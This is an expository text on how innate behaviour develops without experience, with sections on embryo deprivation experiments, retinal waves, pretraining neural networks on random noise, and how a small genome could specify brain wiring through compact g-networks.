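Preventing practice is hard in newborn piglets but easier in frog and fish embryos, which absorb drugs from the water they grow in. A researcher can use a drug to keep the embryos motionless for days while their bodies go on growing. If they swim normally once the drug has worn off, they did not need practice to do so.

If the behaviour still appears in a deprivation experiment like this one, the animal did not need the experience that the researchers removed. It may still have needed some other experience that they left in place, and the removed experience might have improved the behaviour.

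If the behaviour does not appear, the experience may be *instructive*, meaning that its pattern determines what develops. It may only be *permissive*, meaning that the nervous system needs some activity to develop but the pattern doesn't matter. Or the treatment may have damaged something else, such as the muscles. The best evidence that an experience is instructive comes from replacing it with a different one and getting a different behaviour.

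### Embryos under anaesthetic

In 1904 Ross Harrison put amphibian embryos under anaesthetic before they had begun to move, and reported that they behaved normally afterwards. Haverkamp (1986) calls this a classic deprivation experiment in *Anatomical and Physiological Development of the Xenopus Embryonic Motor System*. The psychologist Leonard Carmichael did the best-known later work of this kind, which Pfaffmann (1980) describes in *Leonard Carmichael*. Carmichael kept young salamanders and frogs in a weak solution of the anaesthetic chloretone, which prevented all movement but let their bodies develop normally. When he took them out, they swam with as much vigour and coordination as animals that had been free to move throughout.

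Carmichael had firmly believed that the environment shapes behaviour at every stage of growth, and he later wrote that the results "surprised me and almost shocked me". In his papers of 1926 to 1928 he still stressed how hard it is to separate heredity from environment, which looked to Pfaffmann like dodging the obvious conclusion. By 1941, after years of observing cat and guinea pig fetuses, Carmichael wrote that almost nothing was left of his old view about very early behaviour.

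The fetal observations are weaker evidence than the experiments on anaesthetised embryos. A guinea pig fetus touched on the lip late in gestation curls the lip, then brushes the spot with a forepaw, then turns its head, and finally struggles with all four limbs. Carmichael had seen each of these movements many times in younger fetuses, and concluded that they came from growth, not learning. But those fetuses could move in the womb, so they could have practised.

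In the 1980s Lanny Haverkamp and Ronald Oppenheim repeated the drug experiment on *Xenopus*, the African clawed frog, and added measurements. They kept embryos in chloretone or lidocaine from before their first movements until about the time of hatching, 50 to 55 hours after fertilisation. Afterwards the animals swam in the normal pattern, but for several hours they swam more slowly and for shorter distances.

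Haverkamp then paralysed the muscles with curare and recorded the commands that the spinal cord sent to each side of the body, which continue in a swimming rhythm even when the animal cannot move. Two hours after the embryos left the chloretone, their cycles were the same length as those of untreated embryos, and the two sides still took turns half a cycle apart. Because the commands were normal, Haverkamp suspected that the slow swimming came from the muscles or their connections to the nerves.

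He also gave two reasons for caution. The drugs stopped all output from the spinal cord in previously untreated embryos, even when he applied painful stimuli, but he could not be certain that they silenced every neuron inside it. He also found no significant difference in the branching of the neurons that drive the muscles, but he measured fewer than five animals per group on average. These neurons averaged about 19 branches in untreated embryos, 13 after chloretone and 9 after lidocaine, and a study with so few animals could easily miss a real effect of that size.

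### Zebrafish without nerve impulses

Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, silenced the nervous system for longer and tested a more demanding behaviour. When the scene around a six-day-old zebrafish moves, the fish turns and swims in the same direction, which keeps it in place in a stream. This *optomotor response* requires the fish to see, work out the direction of movement, accumulate evidence over several seconds and swim. The team showed the fish stripes moving left or right and measured the proportion of turns in the same direction as the stripes.

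The researchers first deprived fish of vision alone. Fish raised in complete darkness made 94.9% of their turns in the correct direction, compared with 96.7% for fish raised normally. The dark-reared fish were already at 94% on their first trial, so they had not learned the response during the test.

Neurons still fire spontaneously in the dark, so the team reared other fish in tricaine, an anaesthetic that blocks the sodium channels neurons use to fire. The treatment ran from 36 hours after fertilisation, before spontaneous activity begins in the visual system, until testing on day six. The team recorded from single neurons and confirmed that they had stopped firing.

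Immediately after the team removed the drug, 55% of the fish's turns were correct, barely better than chance. This rose to 75% after two hours, 89% after six and 93% after a day, compared with 96% in untreated fish.

This improvement could mean that the drug was wearing off or that the fish were rapidly learning what they had missed. The team kept the fish in the dark while they recovered, which limited what they could learn from seeing. The team also recorded activity across the brains of three fish as the drug wore off. Cells that respond to movement in one direction were selective for that direction as soon as they responded at all, whereas learning would have sharpened their responses gradually. Normally reared fish that had spent only one hour in the drug also recovered gradually, though faster. These results make rapid learning unlikely.

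The evidence is weaker for swimming itself. The drugged fish could swim at once, but even after a day they started swimming less than half as often as untreated fish. Many had hunched backs and uninflated swim bladders, which probably explains part of the difference. Barabási and colleagues accept that the circuits that set the swimming rhythm may also need activity to mature.

Tricaine blocks only ordinary nerve impulses. Neurons could still release small amounts of neurotransmitter at random and exchange slower calcium signals, and the team think these processes are probably essential. Their result therefore shows that a visual behaviour can develop without ordinary nerve impulses, but not that it can develop without any communication between neurons.

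The optic tectum is the main visual centre of the zebrafish brain. *Principles of Functional Circuit Connectivity* (Marachlian, Avitan and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that the tectum's basic pattern of connections forms without input from the eyes, while visual experience affects the finer structure.

### Why partial deprivation can mislead

Many earlier experiments had found that deprivation does serious damage. In the most famous, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens and found that the open eye took over much of the visual cortex. Barabási and colleagues argue that such experiments silence some connections while leaving their neighbours active, and that the active connections then displace the silent ones. The damage may come from this competition rather than from the lack of activity.

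The best support for this argument is that blocking all sensory input often does less harm than blocking part of it. When Hubel and Wiesel closed both eyes of kittens, they found the visual cortex surprisingly normal. In the part of the mouse brain that processes smell, blocking one type of receptor rearranges the connections, while blocking every type leaves them largely unchanged.

Competition doesn't explain every case. In fish, frogs and rats, drugs that block certain neurotransmitter receptors in the brain's visual centre prevent the normal pruning of connections from the eye. Barabási and colleagues reply that these drugs block all signalling through those receptors, so the experiments cannot show that nerve impulses in particular are necessary.

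### Chicks that have never seen anything

Chicks peck at small objects soon after hatching, and their aim improves over the following days. In 1956 Eckhard Hess tested whether they learn to aim from their hits and misses. He hatched chicks in the dark and fitted some with prism goggles, which shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side. The chicks pecked at a nail head set in soft clay, so each peck left a dent.

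On the first day, chicks wearing prisms made dents scattered around a point to one side of the nail. A few days later, their dents were closer together, as were those of chicks without prisms, but still centred on the wrong place. The chicks did not learn to correct the error after days of missing, so the link between where a chick sees a target and where it pecks does not seem to come from trial and error. The tighter grouping could have come from practice or maturation, since the chicks were both older and more experienced.

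In 1968 P. J. Rossi reported that newly hatched chicks can adapt to prisms that shift what they see sideways, and that they err in the opposite direction after the prisms come off. Hess's result therefore does not show that the link is fixed, because a capacity can be present without practice and still change with it.

In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them moving points of light, the first thing the chicks had ever seen. In some displays the points moved like the joints of a walking hen, and in others they moved in ways no animal does. The chicks preferred to approach the hen-like movement. They were just as attracted to points that moved like a walking cat, a potential predator, so the preference is for the way animals with backbones move rather than for hens in particular.

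Hatching in darkness prevents visual experience but not spontaneous activity in the visual system. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* describes waves of spontaneous firing in the developing retinas of chicks, turtles, cats, rats and ferrets. The dark-hatching experiments therefore show that the preference for animal movement develops without visual experience, but not that it develops without activity in the visual system.

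### Ducklings that have to hear themselves

Gottlieb's mallards show how a deprivation experiment can miss the experience that matters. Isolating the eggs did not remove the preference for the mother's call, because the embryos could still hear their own calls, but silencing the embryos did.

Gottlieb then investigated what the embryo gains from hearing its own voice. Speed is one of the main differences between mallard and chicken calls. A mallard mother produces nearly four notes a second and a hen little more than two. An embryo's calls vary in speed over a range that includes the mother's. When Gottlieb played recordings to silenced embryos, they developed the normal preference only if the recordings included this natural variation. A recording fixed at the mother's speed was not enough, which would be surprising if the embryo were simply memorising a sound.

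The embryo's own calls also protect the preference. Hearing a chicken's call before hatching shifted the preference to that call only in embryos that could not also hear duckling calls. Replacing one sound with another is the kind of experiment needed to show an instructive role, and the resulting change in preference shows that the content of what the embryo hears matters.

The mallard's preference is still not learned in the usual sense, because the isolated embryos developed it without ever hearing the adult call. Nearly every duckling in the wild hears its own voice, since the embryo makes the sound itself. Evolution seems to have shaped both the bias towards the mother's call and the embryonic calls that maintain it.

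### Waves in the retina before the eyes open

Mice open their eyes about two weeks after birth, but their retinas are active much earlier. Groups of neighbouring cells fire together, and the activity spreads across the retina in a wave about once a minute. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* divides these waves into three stages, each with a different mechanism. Diffuse waves occur from the sixteenth day of gestation until birth, slow and coherent waves during roughly the first ten days of life, and faster waves after that.

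James Ackman and colleagues found that in live mice, each retinal wave produces a matching wave in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that receives signals from the eyes. They also found that the waves tend to start in one part of the retina, as *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* recounts.

Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported in 2021 that the waves also have a preferred direction. Williams writes in *Retinal Activity Prepares Blind Newborn Mice for Vision* that the waves sweep across the retina at random for most of the time after birth, but flow mostly one way in the days before the eyes open. That direction matches the *optic flow*, or movement of the scene across the eye, that a mouse experiences when it runs forward. When the team disrupted the direction of the waves over a long period, neurons in the superior colliculus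 developed abnormal responses to the direction of movement. Crair told Big Think that being ready to detect motion allows a mouse to "respond immediately to environmental threats".

Because waves continued in these mice but with a different pattern, the result suggests that the pattern matters. Stronger evidence would come from reversing the waves and finding neurons that prefer the opposite direction. Teh, Sibille and colleagues (2023) offer a possible mechanism in *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus*. In their computer model, the directional bias of the late waves arranges neurons in the superior colliculus into a map that lines up with optic flow.

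*The influence of spontaneous and visual activity*, a later study, complicates this account. In mice that lack a receptor needed for normal retinal waves in the first week after birth, the retina almost completely lost the ability to distinguish the direction of horizontal movement. The relevant cells were present and responded to light, but were poorly tuned to direction. Raising normal mice without visual experience made little difference.

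The first-week waves therefore matter, but not because they imitate forward movement, since the later waves in the altered mice, between days 9 and 11, had a normal directional bias. The researchers checked two other possible explanations, found no clear answer, and call the mechanism "a mystery". The waves may provide training in detecting motion in the superior colliculus, but their contribution in the retina is unknown.

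### Training a network on random noise

Retinal waves suggest that a neural network could be prepared without real data by first training it on computer-generated signals. Cheon, Lee and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport*, used a very simple signal, random noise. Their procedure for a network that sorts images into ten classes is as follows.

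1. Give the network random initial weights.
2. Make an "image" by drawing every pixel value at random from a bell curve, independently of all the others.
3. Pick one of the ten class labels at random, with no connection to the image.
4. Calculate the network's error on this label and adjust the weights, as in ordinary training.
5. Repeat with new noise and new labels, and then switch to real images with correct labels.

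The network cannot learn to classify anything in steps 2 to 4, because the labels carry no information about the images, but its error still falls. The standard measure of error for such networks, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. When the labels are random, the lowest possible average error is ln 10, or about 2.30, which a network reaches by giving each class a probability of 10% for every image. A network with random weights starts above this because it arbitrarily gives some classes higher probabilities than others. Training on noise evens out these probabilities, while accuracy stays at 10%.

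Cheon and colleagues were mainly interested in a second effect, on how a network assigns blame for its errors. The usual method, *backpropagation*, sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. For a given layer:

error signal = (Wᵀ × error signal of the next layer) × slope of each unit's function

Here W is the matrix of forward weights and Wᵀ is its transpose, the same weights read in the opposite direction. A brain probably cannot do this, because a neuron has no way of knowing the strengths of all the connections further along the chain. Neuroscientists call this the *weight transport problem*. In *feedback alignment*, a more plausible alternative, a fixed matrix of random numbers B replaces Wᵀ:

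error signal = (B × error signal of the next layer) × slope of each unit's function

During training, the forward weights gradually shift until they roughly match B, and the error signals then become useful. This takes a lot of data, and the final accuracy is lower than with backpropagation.

In a network with 100 hidden units, the team found that noise alone causes much of this shift. The angle between the forward and feedback weights started close to 90 degrees, meaning they were unrelated, and fell markedly during training on noise. The network then learned real images faster. Training on noise after the real data did not improve the match between the weights.

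The table gives the accuracy of two-layer networks on five standard image collections, as percentages averaged over three runs.

| Images | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Feedback alignment after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.8 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 88.9 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| Ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10) | 54.0 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
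| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 24.6 | 20.2 | 24.5 |
| Ten kinds of object, few labelled examples (STL-10) | 42.7 | 36.2 | 41.0 |

Noise training closes most of the gap with backpropagation in every row but never surpasses it, so the main gain here is the removal of a handicap that engineers can avoid by using backpropagation. The networks are small and simple, and all of them score far below modern image classifiers on the harder collections. The team also reported better accuracy on digits that they had shifted, rotated or resized, which they attributed to the simpler weights that noise training produces. They reported faster adaptation to new tasks as well, and attributed it to the closer match between forward and feedback weights.

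### Noise and overconfidence

A follow-up study, Cheon and Paik's *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), applied the same idea to networks trained with ordinary backpropagation and examined their calibration. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers measure this by sorting a network's answers into groups by confidence and taking the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The average of these differences, weighted by group size, is the *expected calibration error*. For example, if a network is 90% confident on half its answers but gets only 60% of them right, and is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

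Cheon and Paik trained networks of two to six layers on 500 to 32,000 images from CIFAR-10. Without noise pre-training, most of the networks were overconfident, especially deeper ones trained on little data. Noise pre-training reduced the calibration error at every combination of depth and data they tried, and reduced it most where it had been highest. The benefit persisted when they compared networks with the same accuracy, so higher accuracy alone did not explain it. Networks pre-trained on noise were also less confident about photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, and this made it easier to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

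Random weights arbitrarily favour some classes, so an untrained network gives confident answers without any basis. Training on a small dataset starts from that overconfidence. A network first trained on noise starts by assigning each class a probability of about 10%, and its confidence rises only as real data warrants it.

Cheon and Paik published a version of this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026, according to KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability* (2026). They suggest that the method could reduce confident false statements by large language models, because these also produce probabilities, but they did not test it at that scale. Language models also go through far more training after initialisation than these small networks, so an advantage at the start has more opportunity to fade.

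### How closely noise resembles spontaneous activity

Cheon and Paik acknowledge that spontaneous activity takes the form of waves and local synchrony, but argue that it is statistically random overall. This claim is the weakest part of their comparison between spontaneous activity and random noise. Every pixel in their noise is independent of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring cells in a retinal wave fire together, and the wave's timing, starting points and direction follow regular patterns. *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves* describes the waves as "spontaneous but not random".

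The structure of retinal waves matters because a learning system could use it. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) applied a learning method that extracts slowly changing features to simulated retinal waves. The learned units resembled *complex cells*, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge wherever it falls within a small area. Independent noise contains no edges and nothing that changes slowly, so the method could not have learned these units from it.

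The choice of noise also matters for *implicit neural representations*, networks that each store a single image or video by learning to give the colour at any position. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* compares such networks after pre-training on several kinds of noise. Those pre-trained on unstructured noise became much better at fitting new images but were poor at removing noise from a corrupted image, which requires some knowledge of what images look like. Those pre-trained on noise with the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural images did well on both tasks, about as well as networks pre-trained on real data.

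A second difference is that Cheon and colleagues give the network a label for every piece of noise and correct it when its output doesn't match. As far as anyone knows, an embryo's retina receives no such labels, and biologists usually explain the effect of retinal waves by local rules that strengthen connections between neurons that fire together.

*Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks* (2024) comes closer to biology on both points. Its networks receive artificial activity at their inputs before they encounter their environment, and their connections change by the same rules in both phases. At each step, the activity o changes according to:

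new o = o + α(μ − o) + random change

The activity drifts back towards a mean μ at a rate α while random changes push it away, so it varies smoothly over time, unlike independent noise. The random changes at different inputs can also be correlated, so that some inputs tend to be active together. An outer loop can adjust the rate, the mean and the correlations to tune the signal the network develops on. The equivalent in an animal would be a genome that specifies the source of the embryo's experience, as the mallard's genome does by making the embryo call.

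The most important difference is that a mouse can already detect motion when it opens its eyes, while a network pre-trained on independent noise still classifies images at chance. The pre-training does not improve the network's innate performance, but the network learns better once it is trained on real data. Noise pre-training changes the initial weights in a way that helps with learning in general, but it stores nothing in them about the task.

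### Which abilities develop without activity

Pre-training on noise or waves can model only abilities that depend on activity before birth or hatching, and some innate abilities do not. The swimming rhythm of frogs and the optomotor response of zebrafish develop with little or no nerve firing, so both fit the description "wired without activity" if "activity" means nerve impulses. The mallard's preference for its mother's call fits "trained before birth on self-made signals". The mouse's sensitivity to the direction of movement fits it more tentatively, because it is still unclear how far the waves act as training. The chicks' aim and their preference for animal movement could belong to either group, because the chicks had spontaneous activity in the egg.

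One proposed explanation for the difference is that fish and frogs develop in the open, where vision can guide development as soon as their eyes connect to the brain. Reptiles, birds and mammals develop in the dark of an egg or womb. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* suggests that retinal waves evolved in these animals as a substitute for vision. This would explain why *Xenopus* tadpoles have no retinal waves. It explains zebrafish less well, because their retinal cells fire spontaneously before they connect to the brain, yet the fish developed normal direction selectivity without that firing.

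No experiment has settled whether mammals need practice before birth in order to walk. When researchers blocked the release of neurotransmitter from all neurons in mouse embryos, the brain's structure still looked normal, but the mice died at birth, before they could have walked. Mammals also have plenty of opportunity to practise in the womb. Dewolf, Sylos Labini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Development of Locomotor-Related Movements in Early Infancy* that human fetuses kick thousands of times before birth, and suggest that such movements help tune the spinal cord to the mechanics of the body. Chick embryos adjust their muscle activity when an experimenter splints an ankle, so even before hatching, sensation from the legs reaches the circuits that move them. A newborn calf may therefore have kicked for weeks before it takes its first steps, and it is unknown whether it would walk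 as well without having done so.

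## How a small genome can specify a large brain

Frog embryos and young zebrafish can build working circuits with little or no nerve firing, so the wiring of those circuits must depend mainly on genes and the chemistry of the growing embryo. A mammal's genome, however, is far too small to list every connection in its brain, a mismatch that Zador named the *genomic bottleneck*.

### Counting the bits

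Each base in DNA is one of four kinds, so it can carry two bits of information. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ bases, so it can hold about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes, which is about as much as a compact disc.

Zador compares this with a brain of 10¹¹ neurons that each make about 1,000 connections, or 10¹⁴ in all. The simplest way to record a connection is to name the neuron at the other end. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the full list needs:

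10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's connections would take up about 460 terabytes, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. Including their strengths would add a few bits per connection.

The same calculation gives a different result for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table with a row and a column for each neuron has 91,204 entries. At one bit per entry, it would fill less than a thousandth of the worm's genome, which holds 2 × 10⁸ bits in its 10⁸ bases. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain, as one would expect if the genome specified each connection. The human genome is about 30 times the size of the worm's, but the human brain has some 300 million times as many neurons.

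### What the count assumes

The size of the shortfall depends on how one lists the connections. For the human cortex alone, a table with a cell for every possible pair of its 10¹⁰ neurons would need 10²⁰ bits, according to *Cellular computation and cognition*, which calls this an absurd way to build a brain. Some researchers allow only one bit for each synapse, which makes 10¹⁴ bits. That is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold, so the genome is too small by either count.

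The genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits are an upper bound on the information it contributes to the brain. It would contribute all of them only if every base had a function related to the brain, which *Lost in translation* calls implausible. The same DNA also has to build the rest of the body.

The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as the human one. Zador infers that the human genome could have been much bigger, and that its limited capacity may be an advantage because it favours simple, general wiring. The lungfish is weak evidence for such an advantage, since it does not show what kept the human genome small. Even a human genome 40 times larger would be too small, by a factor of about 15,000, to hold a full list of the brain's connections.

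The most important assumption is that each connection is independent of the others and has to be exactly right. *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”* argues from the mathematics of data compression that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it. If so, the brain must be far less complex than a list of its synapses suggests, and the list must be highly redundant.

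That reasoning covers only what the embryo's instructions determine. Chance events during growth and the animal's own experience also shape the wiring, adding information that is not in the genome. *Cellular computation and cognition* estimates that if each cortical neuron could make or withdraw a synapse on just ten others in adulthood, those changes could store 10¹¹ bits, about 17 times the capacity of the genome. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person.

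The human genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections one by one. The arithmetic does not show how much of a newborn's wiring follows from inherited rules and how much from chance or activity before birth.

### Rules that wire many neurons at once

A *wiring rule* is a compact instruction that determines many connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size, and is the same length for a billion neurons as for a hundred. Real embryos have richer rules available than this one, which Zador says would probably not produce a very interesting nervous system.

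Some of these rules depend on cell-surface molecules that growing nerve fibres use to find their destinations. If each neuron either carries or lacks each of *k* kinds of molecular tag, there are 2ᵏ possible combinations. Ten tags can distinguish 1,024 neurons, and 37 can distinguish more than 10¹¹. *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* describes a model by Barabási and Barabási in which the genome encodes operators instead of links. Each operator responds to the combination of gene-regulating proteins in two nearby neurons, and either helps a link form between them or blocks it.

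Each neuron must acquire the right tags, but a list assigning them would bring back the storage problem. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that cell division assigns them instead. Related cells tend to have similar patterns of gene activity and to lie near one another, so the embryo's cell lineage produces gradients of gene activity across the tissue. Growing nerve fibres could follow these gradients. The paper estimates that a naive list of a mouse brain's connections would take up roughly 10 terabytes, but argues that this figure allows for countless wirings that growth could never produce.

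Repeating a circuit saves even more information. Neuroscientists have long suspected that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit. Suppose this circuit has 1,000 neurons, each connected to 100 others within it. Naming one neuron in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing all the circuit's connections takes 1,000 × 100 × 10, or a million bits. Ten million copies would make up a cortex of 10¹⁰ neurons, and the list would still occupy less than a thousandth of the genome. The long-range connections between copies would need separate rules.

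Finally, a rule can depend on activity. In models of the visual cortex, simple rules for how connections change with use can by themselves produce orderly columns of cells that respond to edges at particular angles. Spontaneous activity such as retinal waves could drive a similar process before an animal sees anything.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that developmental rules such as "connect to your neighbours" readily produce repeated modules, but do not typically produce a network that can do a complex, specific job. No one knows how such rules could give rise to a spider's ability to build a web or a rat's fear of the smell of a fox. Their experiments test whether a small set of instructions can specify an artificial network that does a particular task without training.

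### A small network that generates a large one

The method uses two kinds of network. The *p-network* (for phenotype) does the task, and the much smaller *g-network* (for genome) only produces the p-network's weights. The g-network takes as input binary labels for two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Each digit in a label stands for a molecular tag that the neuron has or lacks. Running the g-network once for every pair of neurons builds the whole p-network.

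In the simplest experiment, the p-network sorted images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 hidden units and ten outputs. Each neuron had a ten-digit label. For a pixel, five digits gave its horizontal position and five its vertical position, while the hidden units were simply numbered.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation:

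1. Give the p-network random weights.
2. Train it briefly on the task. For MNIST this meant 10,000 images, a sixth of the training set.
3. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights, using the labels of two neurons as the input and the weight between them as the correct answer.
4. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's approximation of them.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat the cycle 500 times.

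At the end, they generated a p-network from the g-network and tested it on new images with no further training. This gives its innate performance. They describe the goal as minimising:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀(G) is the error, before any training, of the p-network that genome G produces. H(G) is the amount of information in the genome, which they approximate by the number of parameters (weights and thresholds) in the g-network. The constant γ sets how much extra error is acceptable in return for a smaller genome. In practice they fixed the size of the g-network and reduced the error as far as they could, without choosing a value for γ.

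Step 3 reduces the error in the weights, not E₀, the error on the task. These can differ because a small change in some weights can ruin a network, while a large change in others may have no effect. The alternation compensates for this by starting each round of task training from weights that the g-network can express, so over many cycles the p-network settles on a solution that performs the task and is simple enough to compress.

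For networks with many layers, the cycle failed at first. An untrained g-network produced such poor weights that the signal died out on its way through the p-network, and training could not repair it. The team solved this by mixing the two sets of weights in step 4:

new weights = a × trained weights + (1 − a) × generated weights, with a = e^(−n/20)

Here n is the cycle number. At the start, a is close to 1, so the g-network has almost no influence. By cycle 100, a is below 0.01, and the weights come almost entirely from the g-network.

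The idea of computing a weight from the identities of two neurons is older than the work of Shuvaev and colleagues. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026) describes HyperNEAT, in which a small network takes the spatial coordinates of two neurons and returns the weight between them. HyperNEAT improves the small network by simulated evolution, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, the usual method, because it is far more efficient.

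In step 3, what the p-network learned during its "lifetime" rewrites the genome for the next generation. This is Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired characteristics, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. They argue that the net effect still resembles Darwinian evolution because of the *Baldwin effect*: if learning a behaviour quickly helps animals survive, selection can gradually build that behaviour into the genome until it looks as if learning had been inherited.

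However, this g-network is trained with far more information than natural selection provides. It receives a target value for each of hundreds of thousands of weights, while selection acts on little more than how many offspring an animal leaves. The experiments can show that a compact genome for a task exists, but not that evolution could have found it.

### Why the smallest genome grows with log N

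Counting the parameters of one g-network shows where the saving comes from. The version that Shuvaev and colleagues used for their main MNIST result has layers of 20, 30, 10 and 1 units. Counting a threshold for every unit after the input layer, it has:

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 × 1 + 1) = 951 parameters

The p-network has two sets of weights, so it needs two g-networks to generate them. A third g-network, with 61 parameters, produces the thresholds of the hidden units, and the team stored the ten output thresholds directly. This makes 1,973 parameters in total. The p-network has 322 times as many (636,010).

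Only the first product, 20 × 30, depends on the number of neurons in the p-network. Doubling that number adds one binary digit to each label, which adds two inputs to the g-network and 60 weights to its first layer. Labels for 10¹¹ neurons would have 37 digits, so the g-network would have 74 inputs and 2,220 weights in its first layer instead of 600. The smallest possible genome therefore grows only in proportion to log N, where N is the number of neurons, while the number of possible connections grows with N².

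Other ways of shrinking a network do not scale like this. *Pruning*, which removes connections that matter little, can eliminate 90% of a network's weights with hardly any loss of accuracy, but the network's description must still record which neurons each remaining weight connects. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that this record would take up about 260 terabytes for the sparsely connected human cortex.

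Standard *hypernetworks*, meaning networks that generate the weights of other networks, usually store a set of numbers for each part of the network they generate. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) gives the approximate size of a typical one for an image network:

L·d + h·d·N_in + h·N_out·f²

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of each layer's description, h the width of the hypernetwork, N_in and N_out the numbers of input and output channels in a layer, and f the width of the image filters. The total grows in proportion to the width of the layers, much more slowly than the square of the width but much faster than its logarithm.

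*L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) describes a very different encoding that also achieves logarithmic growth. It uses a grammar in which each symbol expands into four symbols from the level below, which fill the quarters of a square. Each level therefore doubles the width of the connection table, so n neurons need about log₂(n) levels.

But log N is the number of bits needed to tell neurons apart, and specifying a useful wiring may take many more. A genome of B bits can produce at most 2ᴮ different networks, however many neurons they have. Stored at 32 bits per parameter, the 1,973-parameter genome has about 63,000 bits, while the p-network it generates has about 20 million. The genome can therefore generate just a tiny fraction of the possible p-networks, and only an experiment can show whether any of them performs the task.

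### Performance before any training

For images, the answer was yes, to a surprising degree. The table shows accuracy on images the networks had not seen. For the CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, the p-network was a nine-layer convolutional network with about 1.4 million parameters. A network with random weights gets about 10% right on either collection.

| Images | Parameters in the genome | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
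|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated MNIST weights among the connections to check that the g-network had captured more than the general range of the weights. Accuracy fell to chance, so the innate performance depended on which connection had which weight.

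The compression ratios depend on how oversized the original network was, and 636,010 parameters is a lot for recognising digits. The g-networks also encode only the weights. The team kept the convolutional layout of the CIFAR-10 network fixed, whereas an animal's genome has to specify the layout too.

In the video game BeamRider, the p-network chose one of nine actions from an image of the screen. It had 3.3 million parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning. A network compressed 492-fold scored almost as high as the trained network on its first game, and performance stayed at about that level up to roughly 3,500-fold compression, when the genome had fewer than 1,000 parameters. Space Invaders gave similar results. Training raised the BeamRider score only about twofold, however, so the game is a less demanding test than the image tasks.

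The task most like a newborn's first run was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body earns reward by moving forward quickly. With random weights, the body flails on the spot. With weights from a g-network, it ran almost as well on its first attempt as it ever did after training. The main result used only 4.9-fold compression, so the genome was about a fifth of the size of the network, and higher compression modestly lowered the starting performance. The p-network had just 6,092 parameters, which left much less to compress than in the image-recognition and video-game tasks, where the ratios reached the hundreds and thousands.

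Compression also changed how the cheetah moved. After thousands of attempts, networks that started from random weights typically earned reward in odd ways, such as tumbling on the head or gliding upside down. The compressed networks learned only conventional running. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest that the small genome was too small to encode solutions that depended on quirks of the simulator.

They also modelled why evolution would favour good innate performance. In their model, the probability p that an animal is still alive changes at each step according to:

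p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))]

The constant α sets how much mistakes matter for survival, and c(t) is the share of correct responses at time t. If α is 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 0.6% chance of dying at each step, and one that guesses and is right 10% of the time has a 9% chance. Over several dozen simulated generations, animals born with the skill completely replaced those that had to learn it. This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The team also note that the model cannot explain why so many mammals are helpless for so long after birth.

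### Learning after the head start

Zador suggested in 2019 that structured wiring at birth lets animals learn very rapidly. Shuvaev and colleagues did not find this effect in their experiments with g-networks on CIFAR-10. A compressed network began with higher accuracy than a randomly initialised one but then improved along the same curve, as if it had started further along it. This surprised them, and they concluded that good initial performance and fast learning are separate properties.

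In the MNIST experiments, the network with shuffled weights began at chance but then learned markedly faster than one with ordinary random weights. Generated weights can therefore speed up learning just by having a suitable range of values, even if they encode nothing about the task.

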